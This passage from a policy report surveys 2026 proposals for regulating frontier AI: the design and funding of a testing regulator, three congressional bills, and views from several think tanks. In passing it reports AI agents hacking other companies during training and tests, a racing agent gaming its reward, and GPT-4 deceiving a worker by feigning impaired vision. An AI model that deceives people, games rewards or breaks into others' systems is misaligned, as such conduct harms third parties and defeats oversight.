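**Independence.** A regulator funded by the industry may go easy on it. FINRA's majority of public governors is meant to prevent this, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public governors' interests change and the board's priorities change with them. Independence from politicians is also difficult because, as Thomas points out, the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would therefore rely on the private board, whose members would serve for more than four years and could be removed only by the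 board itself. This would make the board more independent than an ordinary agency, although its supervisor would still answer to the president.

**National security.** An AI tester might discover a new way to attack a power grid, whereas FINRA has never learned a national security secret by examining a broker. A body with early access to every leading company's models would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group of cleared intelligence staff to help improve the tests without writing them. They also want to settle in advance what the public, the company and the government each learn, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits.

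**Legitimacy.** Allied governments will hesitate to accept the judgement of a body that American companies fund, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups and protect the funding for tests of privacy and other rights. This would considerably widen the body's job, and the body would probably need separate teams to finish within thirty days.

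**Access and talent.** Companies currently decide whether outsiders can test their models, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Good testers are even harder to get than access. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. The Institute for Progress's budget for CAISI would allow less than half that per employee, including all other expenses.

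Most people with the right experience have worked for AI companies. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Nguyen and colleagues propose recruiting students by paying for their studies in return for public service. They also propose conflict-of-interest rules to stop evaluators from using their position as a stepping stone to a job at an AI company.

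Nobody has a settled method for assessing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate soon goes out of date because companies keep changing their models. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and state openly that early verdicts are provisional.

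Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had been "shown to be effective and robust", but if the science of measurement is as immature as Nguyen and colleagues think, companies could argue for years that the tests had not met that standard. Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wants a precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Congress could provide one by setting a date for the change, though the regulator might then have to enforce tests known to be imperfect.

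### Who should pay for what

Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three jobs and fund each separately. The first is writing the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested", and no AI company's money should pay for it. Industry money would instead pay for the second job, providing the software and equipment that all evaluators use. An engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, could manage this so that different evaluators' results were comparable. The third job is the evaluations themselves, which institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out. For example, RAND could contribute its experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

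Under this plan, a company could pay for the laboratory equipment without influencing the pass mark. But Nguyen and colleagues do not name the neutral funder of the specifications, and they are vague about who would pay the evaluators. They propose tying companies' funding to access, which suggests that some industry money would reach the evaluators.

Thomas's neater solution is to charge the firms that supply computing power and let them pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single AI developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the regulator's budget. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge, as a percentage of spending on compute. He designed it to fund the whole regulator, but it could also pay for the evaluations alone.

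### How far the credit-rating comparison holds

Nguyen and colleagues see the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis as the closest precedent for companies paying their own evaluators. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Lorica (2026) recalls in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that many shaky securities received top grades. Banks could also choose their agency, so a strict agency risked losing business to a more generous competitor.

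A single compulsory body for AI would remove that last temptation, because a company that disliked the verdict could not take its model elsewhere. The body would still depend on very few funders. Thomas expects companies to want their rivals scrutinised, since each rule burdens some firms more than others, and this should help with enforcement. It would help less with a rule that delayed every company's releases equally, because they might all want that rule weakened.

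The comparison fits a market of private auditors much better. Alongside its voluntary commitment with the companies, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, it will be in much the same position as the banks were.

A test can still be sound when the tested firm pays for it, however. Lorica would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, the product-safety organisation, for its independent standards and long tradition of studying how products fail. Manufacturers pay it for testing too. But if it approves a faulty heater, the heater may soon catch fire and expose the mistake, whereas the bad mortgage securities looked sound until house prices fell. The mistakes in a lenient AI review would be more like those with the securities,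 because a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until somebody uses it. This is a good reason to keep industry from funding the specifications, even if companies pay for much of the rest.

### One model under review

Thomas would begin with a review threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations, while Hassabis would define frontier models by their benchmark scores. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, and its scores on programming and hacking benchmarks are among the highest in the world. The model would be covered under Hassabis's definition but would not be reviewed under Thomas's threshold.

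In the voluntary phase, the company might not submit the model at all, or might submit it only a week before release, since "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. Even with the full 30 days, testers would start two months after the programmers began using the model. That delay matters because the agents of summer 2026 did their damage during companies' internal training and tests. With the access to internal systems that Nguyen and colleagues want, the regulator's testers could have started in January.

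The testers ask the model to break into a simulated electricity company, and it succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, or 15 per cent. The model fails if the specification allows 10 per cent, but it would pass if companies had helped to write the specification and set the limit at 25 per cent. Twenty attempts are too few to be sure of either result, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. With 200 attempts and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to between 10 and 21 per cent, just enough to fail the model under the 10 per cent limit and pass it under the 25 per cent one. Good shared infrastructure could make 200 attempts feasible within the month and let a second evaluator repeat them.

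One of the successful attacks used a previously unknown software flaw. If the regulator had settled its disclosure rules in advance, the public would see a poor cybersecurity rating, the company would learn what went wrong, and cleared officials would get the details they needed to warn real electricity companies. Without such rules, the testers might not be legally allowed to tell the company what to fix.

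On 28 March the testers decide the model has failed the strict limit. During the voluntary phase, the company could release it anyway and accept the bad publicity. Under a compulsory system, it would have to add safeguards and try again, or contest the finding. Under Thomas's proposal, a dispute would go first to a settlement process and, if that failed, to formal adjudication, with appeals to the board, the supervisor and a federal court.

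If the testers were short of staff and had no verdict by 31 March, the outcome would depend on whether a missed deadline counted as permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different scheme that would rely on CAISI and warns that such a review binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

In May the company gives the released model new tools, and its success rate in the simulated attack rises to 40 per cent. A certificate for the March version would not reveal this, but continuous monitoring might. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never submit it to anyone, because it would not need to sell the model in the United States.

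### The three federal proposals of December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Thomas also prefers Commerce to the SEC, because Commerce already houses CAISI and the SEC lacks the expertise to test a model for cyber or biological threats.

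| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Power to block | Government may stop a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary may block a release or order an emergency halt |
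| Evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Start | Depends on having verifiers ready | Depends on having verifiers ready | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. It grew out of a June draft by Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the part on frontier AI as a bill in July. In that version, a company that received an emergency order could demand a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives the maximum penalty for a violation as $10 million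 per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, private verifiers would judge whether a company's own safety framework was adequate. Checking a process is consistent with what Nguyen and colleagues say about measurement. But it lets companies and their verifiers decide what "safe" means, which is the decision Nguyen and colleagues most want to keep free of industry money's influence.

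MONITOR would introduce full licensing. A model could not go on sale without approval, so a late review would delay its release. This protects the public if the verifiers are slow, but companies would have to wait whenever the verifiers were short of staff, and would probably press for quick approvals.

SAFE would have the government set standards and test models before a company uses them internally and again before release. Evaluators would work inside the company, so they would not have to take copies of its models elsewhere, which should reduce the risk of theft. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger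 protections.

SAFE is also the only one of the three that deals directly with automated AI research. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing frontier models, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated research. The Institute for Progress's thresholds would only have encouraged a company to slow down.

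Under SAFE, government evaluators would examine the hypothetical model before the programmers began using it in January. Under MONITOR, it would have to wait for approval in March. Under FRONTIER, the company could probably sell it on schedule if its framework was in order, unless the government judged the model dangerous enough to stop.

However, most of SAFE would take effect slowly. If the president signed it in March 2027, the 18 months would end in September 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The government could use the emergency power earlier, but without the evaluators and standards meant to help it judge when a model was dangerous. Congress could shorten the gap by sending evaluators into the few largest companies first and writing the detailed standards afterwards.

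### Which institutes support the bills

Institutes had months to respond to FRONTIER, but the text of the other two bills appeared only in early December. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation called the July version of FRONTIER the most promising proposal to date, because it licenses verifiers and does not write technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, also endorsed it, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes. That accountability is essential, because competition for customers helped make the rating agencies lenient.

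The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers because adequate tests do not exist yet. It argues that the few small groups doing the best independent work depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that licensing would attract investment to the field. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier companies, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry. It was discussing an earlier blueprint rather than endorsing SAFE, but its argument supports SAFE's approach, which would still require the government to hire assessors.

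Preemption divided the institutes more than testing did. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the June draft the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance, because it would override so many state laws (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). According to ArcaMax, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed preemption. Trahan's revision should satisfy much of this criticism, but it may lose supporters who wanted one national rule. King's endorsement does not automatically carry over to the revision.

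The Council takes no institutional positions on policy, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote before the December texts existed. SAFE is closest to their advice on specifications and internal access, while FRONTIER and MONITOR are closer on using evaluators from outside government. A compromise could have the government set the standards and the regulator, rather than the company, choose and pay outside evaluators.

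Any of these bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to let companies form a voluntary version of the regulator without breaking competition law. This body could draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could limit its AI purchases to companies that complied. The companies that joined first would shape rules that Congress might later make compulsory, so the government would need to secure neutral funding for the specifications before those companies began work.

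## Cato, R Street and other institutes on the American right: limits on regulation

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the United States needs an AI regulator and ask how to design a good one. Several institutes on the American right are more concerned that a federal regulator, or separate regulators in all fifty states, would regulate badly. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute both argue for restraint but accept some rules. Both want Congress to pass a national AI law, largely to override state laws they consider worse.

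### Doubts about the danger

One argument for restraint is that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak to justify costly rules. In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative, free-market institute, argues that the economics of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* are poor even if one accepts its account of the technology. He says readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if it depends on a plainly absurd premise, and he also has doubts about the policy advice in *AI 2040*.

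This is a fair warning about long stories, which can make a policy seem to follow from events the writers invented. But the parts of Plan A do not all depend on each other. Someone who finds its forecast of economic growth ridiculous could still want auditors to check how much compute a company uses to automate research, because an AI agent can break into a hospital's network even when the economy is growing at 2 per cent.

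Pethokoukis wrote in mid-July, just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. Sceptics then had to consider whether ordinary precautions would have prevented the break-ins. In Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, experts say developers can test language models and largely control them with well-established security and policy measures. If so, a government could enforce basic standards without creating a new agency. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the Hugging Face attack and were less optimistic. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

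Companies with so much money and talent neglected well-known precautions, which is odd even if the optimists are right. One likely reason is that other organisations bore much of the damage. Free-market economists generally accept that firms take too little care when somebody else bears the damage from their mistakes, though many would rather make the firms liable than license them. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence to liability.

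### Small firms and large ones

Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that a mistake in AI policy could hurt small businesses, economic growth and national security. In his statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he accuses states of importing European-style regulation. The argument about small firms is strongest where compliance costs every firm the same amount. For example, a law that required $500,000 a year in legal work and record-keeping would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million, but only 0.001 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion.

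Frontier laws usually avoid this problem with thresholds. Under California's SB 53, for example, only developers with revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. The objection is stronger against other state laws. Duball notes that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decision-making, which many small companies sell or use. Start-ups also build products on frontier models, so a regulator that delayed a model's release would do them some harm.

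The large companies might also shape the rules in their own favor, as George Stigler's theory of regulation predicts, and several now ask for regulation. This is a serious objection to a FINRA-style body, but it also applies to self-regulation, where the companies write the rules themselves.

### The power to punish a company

Politicians can capture a regulator too. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the legal scholar Gadinis (2026) opposes a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standards and audits. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues more broadly that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. A government that can shut a company out of a market can presumably also influence what the company's models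 say.

Recent events support his argument. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal court set the designation aside on 27 August 2026. Earlier that year, export controls forced the company to disable one of its models. Supporters of AI regulation should take these cases seriously, since most of their proposals would give officials more ways to hurt a company they disliked.

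However, officials did all this with existing powers and without an AI regulator. A well-written statute could restrain them by specifying the grounds for an order and giving the company a quick hearing, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done. So Londoño's argument supports careful drafting more than it supports leaving the law alone.

### The lead over China

Thierer wants the United States to win what he calls the "computational revolution". On its *American Innovation* page, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which is aligned with President Trump, describes the American lead as slight. Even a modest delay could matter if the lead is only months, and Chinese developers working in their own country would not have to follow American rules.

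How much a rule would shorten the American lead over China in AI depends on what it delays. The Institute for Progress estimates the lead at about eight months. A 30-day review before release would shorten it by an eighth if all work stopped during the review, but developers would keep building the next model. A cap on research would shorten the lead much more, which is why the AI Futures Project wants China to accept one too.

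AFPI also says Chinese developers have kept up by stealing and sabotaging American AI. If so, requiring companies to secure their models would help preserve the American lead by making theft harder. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against limits on development that bind only Americans, but a weak one against security standards.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

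On 29 September 2026, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and published a voluntary agreement with them. He called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" is just his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord.

According to Duball, the companies have committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, and to giving oversight staff enough authority to prevent unintended hacking. Outsiders will assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board will review internal reports on how the controls are working. The New York Times reported that week that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. The committee could help by giving such concerns another route to the board, provided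 that someone includes them in the reports.

The Biden administration obtained similar promises in *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then available. The new agreement focuses more on how a company runs itself, which makes sense after a summer in which agents escaped during internal training and tests.

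Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" because it sets out a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI. The agreement would appeal to a libertarian because it creates no agency and lets companies revise their controls as soon as they find a better method, whereas Congress may take years to amend a law.

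But he also says that it leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered. He took up two of them in separate articles that month, asking how to limit the government's power over AI companies and whether a federal law should replace the states' rules. A voluntary agreement cannot settle either question, because it does not restrict what officials may do to a company that refuses to sign and cannot override a state law.

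The agreement's most obvious weakness is that nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of what its agents do, the board may demand improvements, but the agreement gives no official the power to order them or fine the company for delay. Audits may also be lenient if companies choose and pay their own auditors.

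Supporters can reply that an imperfect agreement now is better than waiting three years for a perfect law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the agreement as a start, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) says it leaves scope for federal legislation. But companies meant their 2023 promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and three years later Congress still has not passed a frontier AI law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* had already warned that treating soft law (promises that no court enforces) as permanent could produce a decade of commitments without accountability.

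A public promise may still have some legal force. If a company tells customers that it monitors its agents but does not, a court may find the claim deceptive. California's attorney general has made a similar accusation against OpenAI. State officials may therefore be best placed to hold companies to the agreement, though many of the agreement's supporters want to reduce states' power over AI.

### Preemption since 2025

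In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explain that it would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing such laws for ten years. R Street argues for a single national policy on the grounds that AI companies sell nationwide, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators.

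On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Its defect was that it would have cancelled state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Republican leaders tried again that November and considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. Alvarez (2025) argued against preemption in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The defence bill passed without a preemption provision.

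Trump then used an executive order of 11 December 2025 to put pressure on the states. The order could not repeal their laws, but a Justice Department task force would challenge them in court. DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026* adds that the Commerce Secretary was to identify state laws that conflicted with national policy and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.

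The task force soon had a success. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought on 9 April against Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days later, and Colorado's legislators moved to replace the law with a narrower one. Because the state conceded so quickly, the case is weak evidence that courts would strike down a law that a state was determined to defend.

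Jung, a lawyer at the technology think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption still needs a bipartisan compromise in Congress. Some supporters had already started asking for less. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* requested only a temporary override of certain state laws while Congress wrote a lasting framework. The June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan paired a three-year override with federal duties, which made it a much better offer to the states than the moratorium.

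Londoño objects to laws that leave the patchwork in place. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), an analysis of Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for frontier AI, he says a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it is "a unifying, preemptive statute". He thinks experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

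The patchwork of state laws on the most capable models is so far fairly small. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, which place most of the burden on a handful of rich companies. If one state requires a report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company can send both within 72 hours. Complying would be much harder if one state required a company to keep records that another required it to delete. Laws on hiring software or chatbots seem more likely to produce such conflicts, because they cover many more companies and uses.

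One way for Congress to replace conflicting rules is a federal floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further. The moratorium was a limit on state rules with no federal minimum. Hung (2026), in a law-journal article, discusses options between these two, including conditional preemption, federal baselines and waivers. American environmental law often lets a state run its own programme if it meets federal standards. A similar AI law might let California keep its incident reports but require every state to use the same definitions. This would address much of the complaint about confusion, but not the objection that some state rules are too strict.

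As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' frontier laws, and none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. The new Congress, with Democrats in control of both houses, will probably be less willing to weaken state law. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026), published after the midterm elections, points out that Trump could still veto any bill. Londoño sees an opening for light rules that address the main concerns. A bargain is conceivable, since Trump wants one national standard and many Democrats want binding duties, but either side may prefer no law to the other's version. Before the elections, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought the most likely outcome was that Congress would pass nothing.

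### A larger government role from the America First Policy Institute

AFPI shares much of the libertarians' dislike of regulation but wants a more capable federal government. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 31 March 2026) asks Congress to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, $50–100 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million.

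Mahmood argues that officials need to understand AI even if they want to regulate it less. He says a small office that followed trends in computing could have foreseen the shortage of electricity for data centres, and the government could have removed obstacles to new supply years earlier. CAISI has received $30 million in total since 2024 and employs 20 to 30 people. Canada has committed $36 million to its equivalent, Singapore $39 million and Britain over $330 million. Recruitment is also difficult because most federal technical staff cannot earn more than $195,200, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000.

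Mahmood wants CAISI to test models for biological and cyber dangers, help agencies adopt AI, set technical standards, and send senior officials a quarterly report on foreign competition. Companies would voluntarily give it confidential forecasts. It would also help American developers win the AI race and oppose foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. This support for industry could conflict with its testing, because an office that promotes a company's exports may hesitate to announce that the company's model is dangerous. Foreign governments would also have good reason to doubt a favourable result. Mahmood wants Congress to bar CAISI from work on diversity and inclusion, but he does not propose separating its testing from its support for industry.

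The funding also has support outside AFPI. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft proposed $100 million a year for CAISI, the top of Mahmood's range.

AFPI also warns about misuse in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which says that AI will help people make new biological weapons and that the country is not ready to stop those capabilities from spreading to its enemies. Londoño sees sanctions without clear limits as a threat to free expression, but AFPI trusts the government more with coercive power. It disagreed with the court ruling that set aside the action against Anthropic, because a supplier to the armed forces had kept control over some lawful military uses of its technology.

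### Whether the incidents changed minds

AFPI's *AI and Emerging Technology* page summarises a report of 11 September, which found that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had attacked the infrastructure of at least ten other companies between April and August. Four days later, Michael Faulkender, the chair of AFPI's AI programme, said the government should address legitimate security risks through "existing authorities". The institute did not call for a new regulator in response to these examples of loss of control.

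Existing law already lets prosecutors charge people with hacking and lets agencies refuse to buy unsafe products. It is less clear which legal authority would let an official inspect an AI agent before its developer releases it. The voluntary testing that Mahmood proposed in March depends on companies' consent.

At the American Enterprise Institute, the October report on state frontier laws accepted mandatory transparency as a starting point, three months after Pethokoukis dismissed *AI 2040*. A researcher can reject a story about superintelligence and still want companies to report break-ins, so the report does not show a change of mind. Thierer had also accepted some transparency and registration in 2023.

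Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology institute, supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would put public authority behind the audits that the Joint Commitment leaves voluntary. The June draft behind the bill was written before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents did not prompt the idea, though they may have increased support for it.

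## Brookings, AI Now and the Knight Institute: present harms and gradual change

Researchers at Brookings, the AI Now Institute and the Knight First Amendment Institute want governments to pay attention to what AI is doing to people now, or to the slower changes it will bring. Several institutes on the right both doubt that superintelligence is near and oppose regulation, but these researchers mostly do not combine the two views. AI Now proposes bans that none of the frontier bills in Congress contain.

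### Brookings before and after the summer of 2026

In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* advised policymakers and researchers to devote "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks, but it also warned of a long-term threat. An AI system pursues the goal its developers specify, and they may specify it badly. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting points in a racing game, and it went round in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. In another, GPT-4 had to hire a person to get it past a test that keeps bots out, and it pretended to have impaired vision so that the worker would help. The article concluded that similar mistakes with a superintelligent system could be disastrous, and that building one would be extremely risky until researchers made progress on alignment.

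The article's case for waiting depended on a forecast of slower progress. It argued that the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023 had ended because more training data and compute now brought smaller and smaller improvements. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only modestly better than earlier models and still made up answers about 37 per cent of the time. In a survey by a professional association of AI researchers, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Giving models more computation while they answered had helped, but mainly in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where the right answer is clear. The article found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician.

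Some of this was weaker than it looked, even at the time. The survey asked whether one approach would be enough, so it provides little evidence about how soon companies would add others. Coding makes up a large part of AI research, so it was the exception most likely to matter, even though it sounds narrow. Anthropic's results in 2026 have since made the claim about technicians out of date.

The article's account of misalignment has held up better. The agents that broke into other companies in 2026 were trying to do well in training and tests, much as the racing agent was trying to collect points. The article also said that the consequences of such errors would stay within particular domains until AI became generally intelligent, but the agents' victims included organisations unconnected to the tests.

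If officials should divide their time by urgency, the advice to them changes when highly capable AI is expected sooner, even if values stay the same. Someone who agreed with the article's priorities in 2025 could therefore reasonably want much more work on loss of control now.

Brookings returned to the subject in September 2026, during an unusually public argument about whether AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the odds of extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent and said that his company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw his comments, made weeks before the company sold shares to the public, as either a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. The marketing explanation seems doubtful, because he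 was admitting that the company had no plan.

Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026) collects answers from scholars across the institution. Brookings introduces it as a discussion of "what regulatory actions are necessary", and so assumes that some are. According to the 2025 article, measures to protect human safety would become necessary only as general intelligence came closer.

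Brookings scholars nevertheless disagree about what should come first. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* would limit federal risk-reduction standards to cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control. It proposes that the law begin with dangers that people can state clearly and measure, and that might disrupt health or financial markets or be hard to correct. This puts loss of control near the top of the agenda, while the 2025 article would have left it for later. The proposed standards also leave out discrimination and job losses. Measurability is an awkward test for this list, because loss of control is probably the hardest of the three to measure, whereas an investigator can count the people a hiring system rejects.

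Elham Tabassi of Brookings, who co-wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' paper on designing a regulator, opposes delay. In September she joined her colleague Kyle Chan on Brookings' podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), where one question was whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more concerned with who does the supervising. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the White House accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection applies equally to a company's safeguards against a rogue agent and to its treatment of customers, so it doesn't depend on whether AI could cause extinction.

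### AI Now: who holds the power

The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, focuses on the companies that make it. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that the push to put AI into everything gives these companies power far beyond their wealth. A firm that supplies the software for hiring, welfare and hospitals influences decisions about people who never chose to use it. The institute writes in a summary of the report that AI is "used on us" as well as by us.

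A hypothetical case illustrates the kind of harm it describes. A state buys software to detect benefit fraud, and the software wrongly stops payments to 2 per cent of 500,000 claimants, leaving 10,000 households without their income for months. The model is small enough to run on an office computer, so it falls far below the compute thresholds in California's SB 53 and MIRI's treaty. Nobody has lost control of the software either, since it is doing the job the state bought it for, but making mistakes.

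According to a summary on the Digital Government Hub, the AI Now Institute thinks that stories about AGI, national competition and inevitable innovation obscure such harms and market concentration. If people believe that AGI is about to cure cancer, or that China is about to get it first, they may readily accept a subsidy for data centres or an exemption from a privacy law, and hardly notice a stopped benefit payment.

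Brennan and colleagues propose a "zero-trust" agenda, which assumes that companies cannot be relied on to assess themselves. They want clear prohibitions on the most harmful uses of AI and independent oversight from data collection to the use of the finished system. They also look beyond legislation to trade unions and community groups, which may be able to stop an employer or a city from adopting a system. In the example, the state would have to deal with independent overseers before it connected the software to anyone's payments, and claimants' groups might persuade it not to buy the software.

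This approach has a practical advantage over most frontier proposals, because a regulator can check whether an employer uses a forbidden kind of software without forecasting what AI will do in 2028. Its weakness is that it regulates uses, and the agents of summer 2026 did their damage during companies' training and testing, before there was a product to prohibit. Oversight throughout a system's life would cover that period in principle, but the overseers would need the technical access and staff that Tabassi and her co-authors were worried about.

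The charge that AGI stories obscure concentrated power is only partly right, because fear of such power shaped much of the AI Futures Project's advice. AI Now and the AI Futures Project distrust the same few companies, but AI Now looks at contracts those companies have already signed, while the AI Futures Project looks at systems they have yet to build. Their remedies could conflict, because licences or strict limits on frontier development might leave the present leaders with less competition. That would worsen the problem AI Now describes unless the government also controlled how the leaders used their position.

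### AI as Normal Technology

In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, best known for its work on free speech, published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will unfold over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

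They expect slow change because a technology has to pass through several stages, each at its own speed, before it transforms anything. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* uses examples from software.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor |
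| Early adoption | Individuals begin to use the products | People make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | People reorganise what they do around the technology | Extreme personalisation of software |

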